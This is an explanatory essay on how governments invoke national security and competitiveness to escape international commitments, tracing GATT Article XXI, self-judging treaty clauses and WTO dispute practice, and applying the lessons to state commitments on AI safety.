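# How states use national security and competitiveness to escape AI safety commitments

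## The ways a state can leave a commitment

International agreements, including treaties on trade, investment, arms and human rights, usually let states act against their promises when national security is at stake. Governments have done the same in agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), in which they promise to limit, test, report on or oversee systems that could cause serious harm. The value of such a promise depends a good deal on how easily a government can get out of it and what consequences follow if it does.

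A recent example comes from trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised one another to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings and to treat all members' goods alike. In the first months of 2025, the United States raised tariffs on imports from almost everywhere. Its average rate rose from about 2.4% in January to 18.6% in early August, the highest since 1933. *The Trump Administration's Trade Policy and the International Trading System* (Dunoff and Pollack, 2025) judges that nearly all of these tariffs violated WTO commitments. When China, Canada and Brazil complained, the United States told each of them that the tariffs concerned national security, and that such questions are "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO.

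The US Supreme Court checked the tariffs on 20 February 2026, when it held that the emergency statute behind many of them does not authorise a president to impose tariffs, according to the American Society of International Law. The case was about who inside the United States may set tariffs, and the ruling did not affect the duties on steel, cars and copper, which rest on another statute. Risvas (2026), in *The US Supreme Court Decision on Tariffs*, expected the practical effect to be limited. That looks right so far, since by November 2026 the United States had imposed new duties of 25% and 12.5% under a third statute, and Brazil was asking for a ruling on them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

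### Five routes out

The United States stayed in the WTO throughout and claimed to be acting within its rules. States have at least four other ways to escape a commitment.

1. A *scope exclusion* keeps a whole field outside an agreement from the start. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
2. An *exception* leaves the field inside the agreement but permits otherwise forbidden action on stated grounds. Russia relied on one when it restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods bound for Central Asia.
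3. A *temporary derogation* suspends some duties during an emergency, normally after formal notice. France gave such notice under the European Convention on Human Rights after the Paris attacks of November 2015.
4. *Withdrawal* ends a state's participation altogether. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after announcing that it would.
5. *Quiet non-performance* means simply not doing what a non-binding pledge describes. NATO members pledged in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of national income on defence within ten years, and several were still below that when the ten years were up.

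The ways of leaving a commitment differ mostly in what they give other states to object to. Nobody can accuse a government of breaking a promise about a field that the agreement never covered. A government that uses an exception stays bound by everything else and may have to defend its claim. Derogation and withdrawal happen openly and on a specific date, but non-performance has no date, so a government risks little by it. Some of the trade deals that the United States struck in the summer of 2025 are so loose that it needed no escape clause. Dunoff and Pollack point out that the preliminary deals with the EU, Japan, Britain and others are not meant to be legally binding, have no outside body to settle disputes, and leave the United States free to return to the tariffs it had threatened.

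### Security and competitiveness as reasons

Whichever route a government takes, it has to give reasons to its own courts and voters and to other states. In *security framing*, it says the choice is necessary for national security. In *competitiveness framing*, it says the commitment is a handicap because rivals who have not signed, or who cheat, will get ahead in markets or technology. These claims differ because a country can lose market share in an industry without becoming less safe, and it can have a serious security problem in an industry it dominates.

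Governments still combine security and commercial arguments. One example is Executive Order 14257, the basis of the April 2025 tariffs, which appears in the White House's *Actions Taken to Deal with the Unusual and Extraordinary Threat* (2025). The order argues, roughly, that foreign tariffs, and foreign policies that hold down wages and consumption, keep American goods out and so cause a large US trade deficit in goods, $1.2 trillion in 2024. According to the order, the deficit hollows out manufacturing, and the American share of world manufacturing output fell from 28.4% in 2001 to 17.4% in 2023. A country with too few factories then depends on foreigners for military supplies. Taken alone, that last step is an ordinary security concern, and the order supports it by noting that US stockpiles of military goods are too low. But the order turns this security argument into a commercial one.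 It imposes a duty of at least 10% on most goods from all trading partners, including allies, and its evidence of unfairness includes Turkey's 60.3% tariff on apples.

In supporting the order, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the deficit had weakened "our economic and national security" (*U.S. Trade Representative Issues Statement on President Trump's Declaration*, 2025). The previous administration also linked the two. *President Biden Adds, Increases, and Maintains Tariffs on Chinese Goods* describes its measures as a strategy that "merges national security with industrial policy", centred on technology and competition with China. This approach covers AI. *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies* (Li and Kasap, 2025) finds that the United States, the EU and Britain all count AI and semiconductors among their priority technologies, and quotes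 a US investment policy that equates economic security with national security.

Governments have a legal motive to present economic aims as security needs. Trade rules let a government shield an industry from a surge of imports, but only for a limited time and generally only if it compensates the exporters. Neither condition applies to a security claim. In the United States, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which presidents have used for steel, aluminium, cars and copper, requires a finding about national security, so a president who wants to use it for industrial reasons needs a security case. For decades, WTO members also hesitated to bring complaints that touched on another state's security, and a government that presents an economic aim as a security need can hope for some of that hesitation.

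### Article XXI of the GATT

In 2025, the United States relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that still governs trade in goods within the WTO. The article has three paragraphs and is an *essential security exception*, a clause that lets a state take otherwise forbidden action to protect its essential security interests.

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b), the one governments dispute, permits any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, and then lists three circumstances: action relating to nuclear materials; action relating to trade in arms or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military; and action in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Paragraph (c) covers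 action members take to meet their United Nations Charter duties to keep the peace, such as carrying out sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

The words "it considers" leave at least part of the judgement to the acting state. The list that follows reads more like facts that an outsider could check. The main dispute about the article is whether the state's own judgement also extends to the list. The United States holds that it does, and WTO panels since 2019 have held that it does not.

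Article XXI has no time limit and does not require a state to give notice, pay compensation or choose the mildest measure that would work. A state that derogates from a human rights treaty typically faces several of these conditions. A study from the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, explains that Article XXI works as a defence, so a state using it need do nothing until another member complains. The state claiming the exception then bears the burden of proof. Li and Kasap propose instead treating security as a "conditional right", so that the complaining state would have to prove that no security interest existed.

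Nearly identical clauses have applied to trade in services and to intellectual property since 1995. All three clauses matter for AI, which crosses borders as goods (chips), services (computing rented over the internet) and intellectual property (protected code).

The drafters saw that the exception could be abused. In 1947 one of the lead American negotiators, quoted in the Cato Institute study, said that it could not be too tight, because governments need some measures purely for security, nor so broad that countries would bring in commercial measures "under the guise of security". For about seventy years members kept that balance mostly by invoking the article rarely and narrowly, and they settled disputes over it by negotiation.

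### What happens when another state objects

The WTO's introductory guide, *A unique contribution*, describes WTO disputes as "essentially about broken promises". A government that thinks another has broken a promise must first ask for consultations. Under the timetable in Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013), it can ask for a panel if 60 days of talks fail. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which is made up of all WTO members. The accused state can block the first request but not the second; the United States blocked Brazil's first request on 24 November 2026.

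The WTO selects three experts, or exceptionally five, to form a panel for each case. They are supposed to report within six months, or three if the matter is urgent, but in practice they take longer. A panel ruled only in 2022 on the steel and aluminium tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed in 2018.

According to a University of Oslo glossary of WTO terms, a panel's report is not binding until the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption comes 20 to 60 days after the report goes to members and is almost automatic, because only a consensus against the report can block it and the winning side would have to join that consensus. The loser then gets a reasonable period to comply. If it does not, the two sides can negotiate compensation, and if they cannot agree, the complainant may ask for authority to suspend concessions, according to the WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute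 settlement*. With that authority, the complainant may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, but nobody can force the loser to remove the measure.

An appeal interrupts this process, and the appeals system has broken down. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing body of seven people, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so a single government can block every appointment. Japan's trade ministry, METI, reports in *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body* that terms of office expired one after another without successors from June 2017, and that nobody was left by December 2020. The body had lost its quorum a year earlier. The EU says in the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019.

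The United States has withheld consent under presidents of both parties. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to begin filling the Appellate Body's vacant seats, and the United States again declined. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. It counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, and in the USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) it complained of "real costs on U.S. interests". The dispute did not begin over security, since the Appellate Body never ruled on Article XXI, but its effect on security cases is large.

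The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and because the Appellate Body has no members, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and also appealed to it a panel ruling on US clean-energy tax credits. A state that relies on Article XXI can therefore argue that a panel has no authority to review its claim, and if the panel reviews the claim and rejects it, the state can appeal and the ruling never takes effect. Dunoff and Pollack think this helps to explain why only three governments had filed complaints about the 2025 tariffs by August 2025.

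Some members have worked around the gap by joining the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. The United States has not joined. In October 2026 members also discussed making panel reports final. The United States instead proposed in March 2026 that a panel faced with a security claim should only note the claim and stop, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The Biden administration had paired a similar proposal with a way for harmed states to get compensation, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports that part.

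### From trade to AI

States' AI safety commitments vary widely in legal weight. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, and the AI Act binds the EU's 27 member states. Most other commitments are political. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to work together on the risks of the most capable systems, and later summits produced further statements. States have also reached bilateral understandings. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The obvious way for a state to leave pledges like these is to quietly fail to carry them out.

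No international tribunal has yet ruled on a state's use of national security to leave an AI commitment. Among other fields, trade law offers the most cases of states invoking security exceptions against one another and of outsiders judging the result. The GATT contains such an exception, as do close to 300 regional trade agreements. Li and Kasap review four panel decisions, the earliest from 2019, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the Cato Institute study counted more than a dozen further disputes in which a government had invoked security. In the seven decades before these disputes, governments had the GATT exception but rarely invoked it.

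The comparison is limited because security is marginal to most of what the GATT regulates. If every member made only honest security claims, trade in goods such as shoes and wheat would continue. An agreement to restrain dangerous AI, however, would be entirely about security. The systems it limited would likely be those with military or intelligence value, so an exception worded like Article XXI could plausibly cover every duty in the agreement.

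Retaliation works less well for AI safety agreements than for trade agreements. A government can answer a tariff with one of about the same value, but it is hard to say what would be equivalent to a skipped safety test. A state that responded by skipping its own tests would also add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

Paragraph (a), on information, has caused little trouble in trade because an exporter knows what tariff it is paying. But promises to report on AI systems, or to let others examine them, are almost entirely promises to provide information. Li and Kasap describe a similar conflict in intellectual property, where secrecy protects critical technologies from attack but accountability requires disclosure. They also note that recent trade agreements increasingly forbid governments to demand source code. A state could use a clause like paragraph (a) to withhold its test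 results, leaving its partners unable to tell whether it was keeping the limits in an AI agreement, even if it was keeping all of them.

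## Who decides that security is at stake

Whether a government could withhold its test results on security grounds would depend on who judges the claim. Treaties address this in a few words, sometimes in a footnote, and international tribunals have spent forty years working out how far they are bound by those words.

A *self-judging clause* is an exception whose wording lets the state that uses it decide whether the conditions for using it exist. The idea is older than the GATT. Many arbitration treaties from before the First World War excluded disputes that touched a country's honour, independence or "vital interests", and even where the text didn't say who decided this, lawyers generally assumed that each country judged for itself. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, describes the period since as a contest in which courts claim a power to review, states respond with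 stronger wording, courts find a way to review that as well, and some states then write something stronger still. The wording did harden in roughly that order, but the dates only partly support the idea that each ruling caused the next clause.

### Plain "necessary"

The least self-judging clauses permit measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, over American backing for the Contra rebels. In its defence, the United States invoked such a clause in the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty. In 1986 the Court held that it could decide for itself whether the American measures fell within the exception. It noted that Article XXI of the GATT covers action that a state "considers necessary", while the treaty covers only "necessary" measures. Necessity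 under the treaty was therefore not "purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party".

In 1929 the scholar Robert Wilson wrote that the presumption favoured each state deciding for itself. After 1986 the presumption was against this, even in a case about armed conflict. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Gulf, the Court applied the same view to a similar clause in a treaty with Iran.

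Investment tribunals then adopted the same rule. These are small panels of arbitrators, many working under the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, that hear foreign investors' claims against host governments. Argentina's economic crisis of 1999 to 2002 led to dozens of such claims. Argentina relied on a security clause in its 1991 investment treaty with the United States, which has the plain "necessary" wording, and argued that it alone could judge when it needed emergency measures. Every tribunal that ruled on the point disagreed. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators held that when states mean to give themselves a right to decide unilaterally, "they do so expressly". In *Enron v. Argentina* (2007), they called self-judging clauses "truly exceptional and extraordinary" and presumed that a clause was not self-judging unless it was clearly drafted that way.

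Review committees later annulled several of these awards in whole or in part, which makes them awkward precedents. According to a later award, ICSID's *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), the committees objected that the tribunals had read into the treaty the much stricter plea of necessity from general international law, which excuses a breach only if it was the sole way to meet a grave and imminent peril. The committees left the rule about express wording intact, and the tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom v. India* repeated it in 2017.

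Plain wording still leaves a government some discretion. The *Deutsche Telekom* arbitrators said they would defer to a degree because a government is closer to the situation and knows more about it. They also said they would not make India prove that no other measure would have worked. But the tribunal makes the final decision, and it can find that the government was wrong.

### "It considers necessary"

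The United States later made "it considers necessary" the standard wording of its investment treaties. Eichberger and the *Seda* tribunal both read this as a response to the 1986 judgment. If they are right, the response took years, since the treaty with Argentina, five years after the judgment, still omits "it considers", and the earliest American treaty that Eichberger cites for the new wording dates from 1995. Canada, Japan and Turkey adopted similar language, perhaps by copying it, though Eichberger admits that this is speculative.

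For decades nobody knew how such words affected a court's power, because courts avoided the question. The United States had used them in 1946, when it accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Acceptance is reciprocal, so opponents could use the reservation too, and Bulgaria did when the United States sued it over an airliner shot down in 1955. The United States first argued that no state may make "an arbitrary determination, in bad faith". In 1960 it instead told the Court that such a determination was final however arbitrary, and dropped the case. It takes much the same position on Article XXI today.

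The ICJ finally ruled on self-judging words in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Bernard Borrel, a Frenchman working in Djibouti's justice ministry, had died there in 1995. Djibouti's authorities called it suicide, but a French investigation found connections to senior Djiboutian officials. When Djibouti asked for the French case file in 2004, a French judge refused. A treaty let either country refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests, and France said this left the decision to its "exclusive discretion". Djibouti replied that this reading would let either country refuse every request without ever answering for it. The Court agreed that France had "very considerable discretion", but held that France must use it in good faith and that judges could review whether it had. It found that France's refusal met that standard.

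Lawyers call this *good-faith review*. The tribunal asks whether a security claim is sincere and plausible, not whether it is right. In practice it looks for some link between the measure and the stated security interest, and for signs that the government had another purpose, such as protecting an industry. WTO panels have applied a version of this test since 2019. The bar is very low, but Eichberger thinks the test is categorically different from no review, because judges who are allowed to examine a claim at all gain considerable influence over how the exception works.

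The 2025 ICSID award in *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* supports this. An American company sought about $241 million after armed groups occupied its avocado plantation during the unrest of 2018. Nicaragua had negotiated with the occupiers instead of using force, and it defended that choice under an "it considers necessary" clause in a Central American trade agreement. The arbitrators required a plausible link to security, as others had, but they also required Nicaragua to invoke the clause in time to notify investors. They accepted the defence for the height of the unrest and refused it for the period after July 2018. The company still lost, because Nicaragua had taken reasonable care. EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* points out that the agreement contains no notice requirement, and that the tribunal cut off the defence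 as soon as the unrest subsided, even though it accepted that the country remained tense.

It is also unsettled which parts of the clause the words "it considers" apply to. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (Bahmaei and Sabzevari, 2023) describes clauses like the GATT's as partly self-judging, meaning that the state decides which measures are necessary and the tribunal decides whether a security interest is at stake. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues) gives the state both decisions and leaves the tribunal to decide only whether one of the listed circumstances, such as war or trade in arms, applies. In *Seda*, the arbitrators let the state define its own security interests, subject to good faith, and remarked that these interests now extend beyond military threats. Earlier tribunals had already treated economic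 collapse as a threat to security.

A sincerity test may also miss the larger problem. *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* (Heath, 2020) argues that honest claims of a new kind, about pandemics, cyberattacks or climate change, threaten the trading system more in the long run than abusive claims do. A tribunal can catch a government that passes off an ordinary steel tariff as defence policy, but it can do much less about one that truly believes its security depends on, say, training a more capable AI model before a rival does.

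### "Shall find that the exception applies"

Some treaties go further with *reinforced self-judging clauses*, which require tribunals to accept the state's decision. The United States included one as a footnote in its 2006 and 2007 trade agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Under the footnote, if a state invokes the exception in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". India uses annexes and exchanges of letters that make the decision "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may review it.

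Eichberger presents reinforced clauses as pushback against good-faith review, but it is more likely that the governments that signed the earliest ones had always believed that a self-judging clause barred tribunals from reviewing its use, and wanted to leave no doubt. India and Singapore signed theirs in June 2005, and the United States and Peru in April 2006. The first award that Eichberger cites in favour of good-faith review, *LG&E v. Argentina*, came in October 2006, and the arbitrators endorsed such review only in passing. *Djibouti v. France* came later still. The American footnote begins "For greater certainty", and while negotiating with Colombia an American representative said that "the invocation of that exception is not subject to court review". India's later practice fits Eichberger's account better. In 2017, for example, India and Bangladesh agreed in a note to read the non-justiciable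 wording into a treaty from 2009.

*Seda v. Colombia* was the first test of the American footnote. American investors planned a luxury hotel and apartments near Medellín, but Colombian prosecutors seized the land in 2016 on suspicion that a criminal organisation had laundered money through it. The investors claimed more than $255 million. Colombia invoked the security exception only in February 2022, three years into the case. It eventually argued that the tribunal had to dismiss the claim without looking any further, and the United States sided with Colombia against the American investors.

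The arbitrators had no doubt that "it considers" made the clause self-judging, but they denied that the footnote ruled out review. A tribunal that "shall find" something still has to make a finding, they reasoned, and the footnote doesn't specify what standard it should use. Colombia had also shown that it could exclude review outright, by using stronger wording in a 2009 declaration with India. The arbitrators were not bound by the two governments now reading the footnote similarly, because Colombia's position had shifted during the case and it could be unfair to investors if two governments settled a treaty's meaning after a claim under it had begun.

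The ICSID tribunal applied a "light-touch" plausibility test, which Colombia passed. The investors argued that the exception at most protected the seizure itself, and that Colombia still owed them compensation. The tribunal held that a measure within the exception does not breach the treaty, so it awarded them nothing.

Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* objects that the tribunal set a nearly impossible threshold for excluding review, even though the plain text of the footnote suggests that review is excluded. The objection is a good one because the arbitrators used the same test they would have used without the footnote. That reading gives the footnote no effect, and treaty lawyers normally assume that every term has some effect. Kho and colleagues rely on the same assumption against the United States when they argue that the list in Article XXI must constrain the state.

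When a state raises its security concern may matter more than the footnote did. Colombia did not dispute that it had identified its concern only shortly before invoking the clause. The *Seda* tribunal saw no time limit in the text and did not hold the delay against Colombia. Under the notice test that the *Riverside* tribunal adopted sixteen months later, Colombia might well have lost the defence.

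| Wording | Example | Who decides | What a tribunal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | US–Nicaragua, 1956; US–Argentina, 1991 | The tribunal, with some deference | Whether the measure was necessary |
| "it considers necessary", with a list of circumstances | GATT Article XXI, 1947 | The state on necessity; the tribunal on the list, though the United States disagrees | Whether a listed circumstance exists, and whether the claim is plausible |
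| "it considers necessary", with no list | Central American trade agreement, 2004 | The state | Good faith: a plausible link and, in *Riverside*, timely notice |
| The same, plus "shall find that the exception applies" | US–Colombia, 2006 | The state | Plausibility, according to the *Seda* tribunal; nothing, according to both governments |
| "non-justiciable" | India–Singapore, 2005 | The state | Nothing, on the wording |

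### What the drafters of Article XXI wanted

The United States bases its reading of Article XXI partly on the article's history. American officials first wrote it for the charter of an International Trade Organization, which was never created because Congress would not ratify the charter, and the GATT's negotiators borrowed the text. Kho and colleagues trace the article through its drafts and think the American reading is wrong, although Kho used to be a lawyer for the US Trade Representative.

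The early drafts did not expressly leave anything to the state's own judgement. When a draft circulated within the US government in May 1946, the armed services thought its exceptions were much too narrow, because they wanted control over raw materials. State Department officials answered that wider exceptions would give other countries "carte blanche" to break their commercial promises. Some in the services wanted each country to be free to act unilaterally, while others argued only about which body should do the reviewing. One service representative suggested the UN Security Council, where the United States would have a veto. The revised text that the United States put to other governments that September exempted wartime and emergency measures "relating to the protection of the essential security interests of a Member", but it still did not include the words "it considers".

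Britain worried about disguised protectionism, and in early 1947 the negotiators added a condition against "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". The Americans had it removed from the security exceptions that spring. In June a State Department lawyer inserted the words "which it may deem necessary", which later became "which it considers necessary". He said he meant only that each member could judge whether a measure was necessary. In July a representative of the armed services asked for much broader language, stating that the rules on settling disputes "shall not apply" to security measures and that each member had "independent power of interpretation". Most of the US delegation rejected this.

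Both sides quote an exchange that took place in Geneva on 24 July 1947. A Dutch delegate asked whether a country could use the exception to build up its farming in an emergency. The American delegate replied that the drafters had avoided wording that would permit "anything under the sun", but added that nobody could deny a member's right to determine its own security interests. Later in the meeting he explained that if a state used the exception, other members could not accuse it of violating the charter, though a member whose interests suffered could still seek redress. Australia withdrew its reservation about the article because of that assurance.

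The United States argues that this shows the drafters ruled out any finding of violation and left harmed states only a *non-violation complaint*, a claim for compensation when a lawful measure takes away an expected benefit. It adds that Argentina and Nicaragua proposed narrowing the article in the talks that created the WTO, and that their proposals failed. Critics reply that no delegate in Geneva expressly endorsed the American view and that the draft charter still provided for ICJ advisory opinions on decisions under any of its articles. They also note that the US delegation rejected the sentence that would have barred review. The United States says its delegation considered that sentence unnecessary because the text already preserved American freedom of action.

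The record probably cannot settle the question. The American delegate's explanation to Australia is hard to reconcile with allowing a panel to rule that a state has broken the rules, but the June insertion and the July refusal suggest that states were not meant to judge every word of the article for themselves. The evidence on compensation is clearer. Australia accepted a wide exception because it expected that states harmed by its use could seek redress.

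### Whether a self-judged promise is still a promise

Judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued at the ICJ in 1957 that a state which keeps the right to decide whether it has an obligation has not legally taken one on. He was discussing a French reservation modelled on the American one of 1946. State Department officials had raised a similar concern in 1947, when they warned that letting every member use national security as a pretext would destroy the new trade organisation. Kho and colleagues argue that if the American reading prevailed at the WTO today, other governments would adopt it to shield any measure they wanted, and the rules would become irrelevant.

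Defenders of self-judging clauses answer that states would not sign without them. American politics in 1947 supports this. Eugene Millikin, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, objected strongly to an international body judging whether American measures served national security, and the State Department had assured Congress that each member could apply the exceptions as its own security required. Defenders could also say that a state can have a duty even if no tribunal can rule on whether it has met it. In *Seda*, the United States did not claim that governments may invoke security in bad faith, but said that the treaty's parties, not a tribunal, should deal with a government that does. That works only if the other parties can see what that government is doing and can respond.

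States differ in how far they insist on judging for themselves whether security is at stake. Ten countries copied the American reservation of 1946, and five of them, including Britain and India, later gave it up. Most third-party governments in the WTO case between Ukraine and Russia accepted that a panel could review a security claim. The United States has been much less willing to accept such review. It ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, after the Court had decided to hear Nicaragua's case.

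## How governments used the trade exception, and how economic aims entered it

Until panels began to interpret Article XXI in 2019, governments worked out what it allowed by using it and by objecting when others did. Voon's *The Security Exception in WTO Law* cites a 1987 count by the GATT's staff. Over four decades, members had discussed nine cases under paragraph (b), eight concerning war or another international emergency and one concerning military supplies. The staff mentioned Sweden's 1975 shoe quotas separately because Sweden had said only that they conformed to "the spirit of Article XXI".

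### Embargoes

Most of the early arguments grew out of political conflicts. In December 1961, when GATT members discussed Portugal's application to join, Ghana's delegate said his country banned Portuguese goods. He called the conflict in Portuguese-ruled Angola a constant threat to peace in Africa and hoped a boycott would push Portugal towards ending it. He also said that each member was "the sole judge" of what its security required. Kho and colleagues found no recorded reply, but this proves little, because Portugal was not yet a member and Ghana owed it nothing under the GATT. The WTO panel that heard Ukraine's complaint against Russia left the episode out of its survey of past practice for that reason.

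The Falklands War led to a much fuller debate. After Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982, the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the EU), Canada and Australia stopped importing Argentine goods. They told the GATT that they were exercising "inherent rights" which Article XXI merely reflected, and the EC added that exercising them required no notice, justification or approval. Spain thought Britain, which was fighting, could rely on the exception, but doubted the others could. Brazil accepted that each state defines its own security interests, but still wanted a justification from states that seemed to have none at stake. Canada replied that many governments had taken similar measures, and that only examining them in the GATT was new.

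Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of Article XXI, including whether a country outside a conflict could declare an emergency on its own account. GATT members instead adopted the *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982). Under the decision, members "should be informed to the fullest extent possible" of security measures, except for information that paragraph (a) protects, and members affected by a measure "retain their full rights". The decision sets no deadline for giving notice and no penalty for failing to, and it leaves open who judges a security claim. The members described it as a stopgap until they agreed on a formal interpretation, which they have never done.

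The United States restricted trade with Nicaragua twice in the 1980s and invoked GATT's security exception, Article XXI, only the second time. In 1983 it cut Nicaragua's share of the American sugar quota, hoping to leave the Sandinista government less money for its military. It refused to invoke Article XXI or to defend the cut in GATT terms at all. A panel found a violation, and the United States let the other members adopt the report but kept the cut, saying that the broader dispute had to be resolved first. In 1985 it banned all trade with Nicaragua and invoked Article XXI. Nicaragua called it absurd that so small a country could threaten American security, and pointed out that the United States had told the UN Security Council that the aim was to deny Nicaragua the benefits of trade, which sounded more like coercion than defence. The United States accepted a panel only on condition that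 it not examine the security claim, and GATT members never adopted the panel's report. Nicaragua got no relief in either case, so the exception mattered less to the outcome than one might expect.

Governments' views of Article XXI also tended to follow their interests. In 1982 the EC denied that it had to justify its use of the article, and it relied on the article again in 1991 against Yugoslavia. In 1996, when American sanctions on Cuba hurt European trade, the EC brought a complaint to the WTO, and the two sides settled before a panel could rule. Kho and colleagues rightly treat the growing opposition to the American reading as evidence that members never agreed on it, though the opposition often came from countries that were losing trade at the time.

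### Cheese, penicillin and shoes

An embargo usually reduces the trade of the country that imposes it, whereas restrictions on competing imports benefit local producers. Governments were giving security reasons for such restrictions within a few years of signing the GATT.

In 1951 the United States restricted dairy imports under the Defense Production Act. Congress called the limits necessary to protect the country's "essential security interests and economy" in the existing international emergency. This wording resembles that of Article XXI but adds the economy. Denmark and the Netherlands complained, and Canada's delegate said cheese seemed to have little to do with national security. The US administration conceded that the limits broke the GATT, blamed a late amendment by a committee that knew little about international matters, and asked Congress for a repeal, which it did not get. In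 1952 the other members authorised the Netherlands to cap its imports of American wheat flour at 60,000 tonnes, and renewed the permission every year until 1959.

Austria restricted imports of penicillin. When other governments asked in 1970 which part of Article XXI covered this, Austria cited the clause on military supplies and said it needed a local source in an emergency. A group of three senior GATT officials answered that other countries managed without such restrictions, so Austria could too, but Austria kept some of its restrictions for another twenty years.

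Sweden's 1975 argument is the clearest example of an economic problem turning into a security claim. Swedish shoemakers had been in decline since the 1960s. The government blamed high production costs at home and its own liberal trade policy, which had let in cheap imports, and it announced worldwide import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots to give the industry time to recover. These reasons were commercial, but Sweden also claimed that falling production had become "a critical threat to the emergency planning of Sweden's economic defence". It argued that its security policy required a minimum capacity in vital industries, so that people could still get essential goods, including shoes, if a war cut off imports.

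Knoll (1984), in *The Impact of Security Concerns upon International Economic Law*, uses Sweden's shoe quotas to show how hard it is to define national security, since armies need to be "both well fed and well soled". No single step in Sweden's argument is unreasonable, but the same reasoning works equally well for food, clothing, fuel or medicine. Other GATT members, many of which had high unemployment, doubted that the agreement allowed the quotas and complained that Sweden had given no detailed economic justification. Sweden denied that it had to consult them but offered to do so. In March 1977 it announced that the quotas on leather and plastic shoes would end that July.

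### Why governments held back

A clause this loose could have excused breaches of most GATT rules. Van den Bossche, who sat on the Appellate Body until 2019, and Akpofure say in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception under Article XXI(b)(iii)* (2020) that governments regarded it as a Pandora's box, best kept closed. On this account, a government held back because others could copy it, and there is direct evidence of such fear. In the cheese affair, a senior US agriculture official warned senators that shielding a few products on security grounds would give other countries "a good excuse" to shut out American farm goods. Democrats in the House of Representatives similarly asked the US Trade Representative in 2006 what would stop others from using a self-defined exception against American exports.

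If governments were careful with the exception because they feared imitation, they should have been more careful when protecting industries than when punishing enemies, since every country has an industry it would like to protect and few can cite a war. That is roughly what happened. The governments that embargoed Argentina claimed inherent rights. In the cases about protecting industries, Sweden appealed only to the spirit of the article, and the US administration disowned its country's law restricting cheese imports.

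Another possible explanation is that the main Cold War rivals had made few trade promises to each other that they could break. The Soviet Union never joined the GATT, and China and Russia joined the WTO only in 2001 and 2012. The case of Czechoslovakia, a founding GATT member that had turned communist, supports this explanation. It complained about American export controls in 1949, and by 1951 it and the United States had suspended all their GATT obligations to each other. But the absence of rivals cannot explain why the United States waited until 2018 to impose security tariffs on steel, because many of the countries it targeted were allies that had belonged to the GATT for decades.

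Governments may also have had a narrower idea of security in the past, although a broad one was available long before they made much use of it. Austria and Sweden treated economic matters as part of national security in the 1970s, and the American statute behind the steel tariffs dates from 1962. The practice has since spread. Gladysz's *The National Security Exception in WTO Law* describes "securitization", in which states bring new subjects, here economic ones, into their concept of national security, and dates its effect on trade to recent years.

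Informal settlement kept the number of rulings down, as with Sweden and Cuba. For most of the GATT's life, an accused government could also block a panel. New rules ended that power in 1989, and the WTO ended the power to block a panel's report in 1995. Hardly any complaints followed in the next two decades, which suggests that these vetoes had not been the main obstacle. The fear of imitation, which restrained complainants as well as users of the exception, fits members' behaviour better.

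Governments have also used the exception more often than the small number of disputes suggests. *QRs Notified with a GATT Article XXI Defense* (2015) quotes a WTO tally of the import and export restrictions that members had reported, in which they cited Article XXI(b) 89 times. The tally does not describe these restrictions, and many may be ordinary controls on weapons. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the 2019 panel's remark that members had "generally exercised restraint", but the panel's survey left out notices that nobody had debated.

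Such disputes became common after September 2016, when Ukraine filed its case against Russia. Van den Bossche and Akpofure count seven security cases in the four years that followed, treating all the complaints about American steel and aluminium tariffs as one. Some of the seven arose from real hostility, between Russia and Ukraine or between Qatar and its neighbours, and would probably have been brought whatever the United States did.

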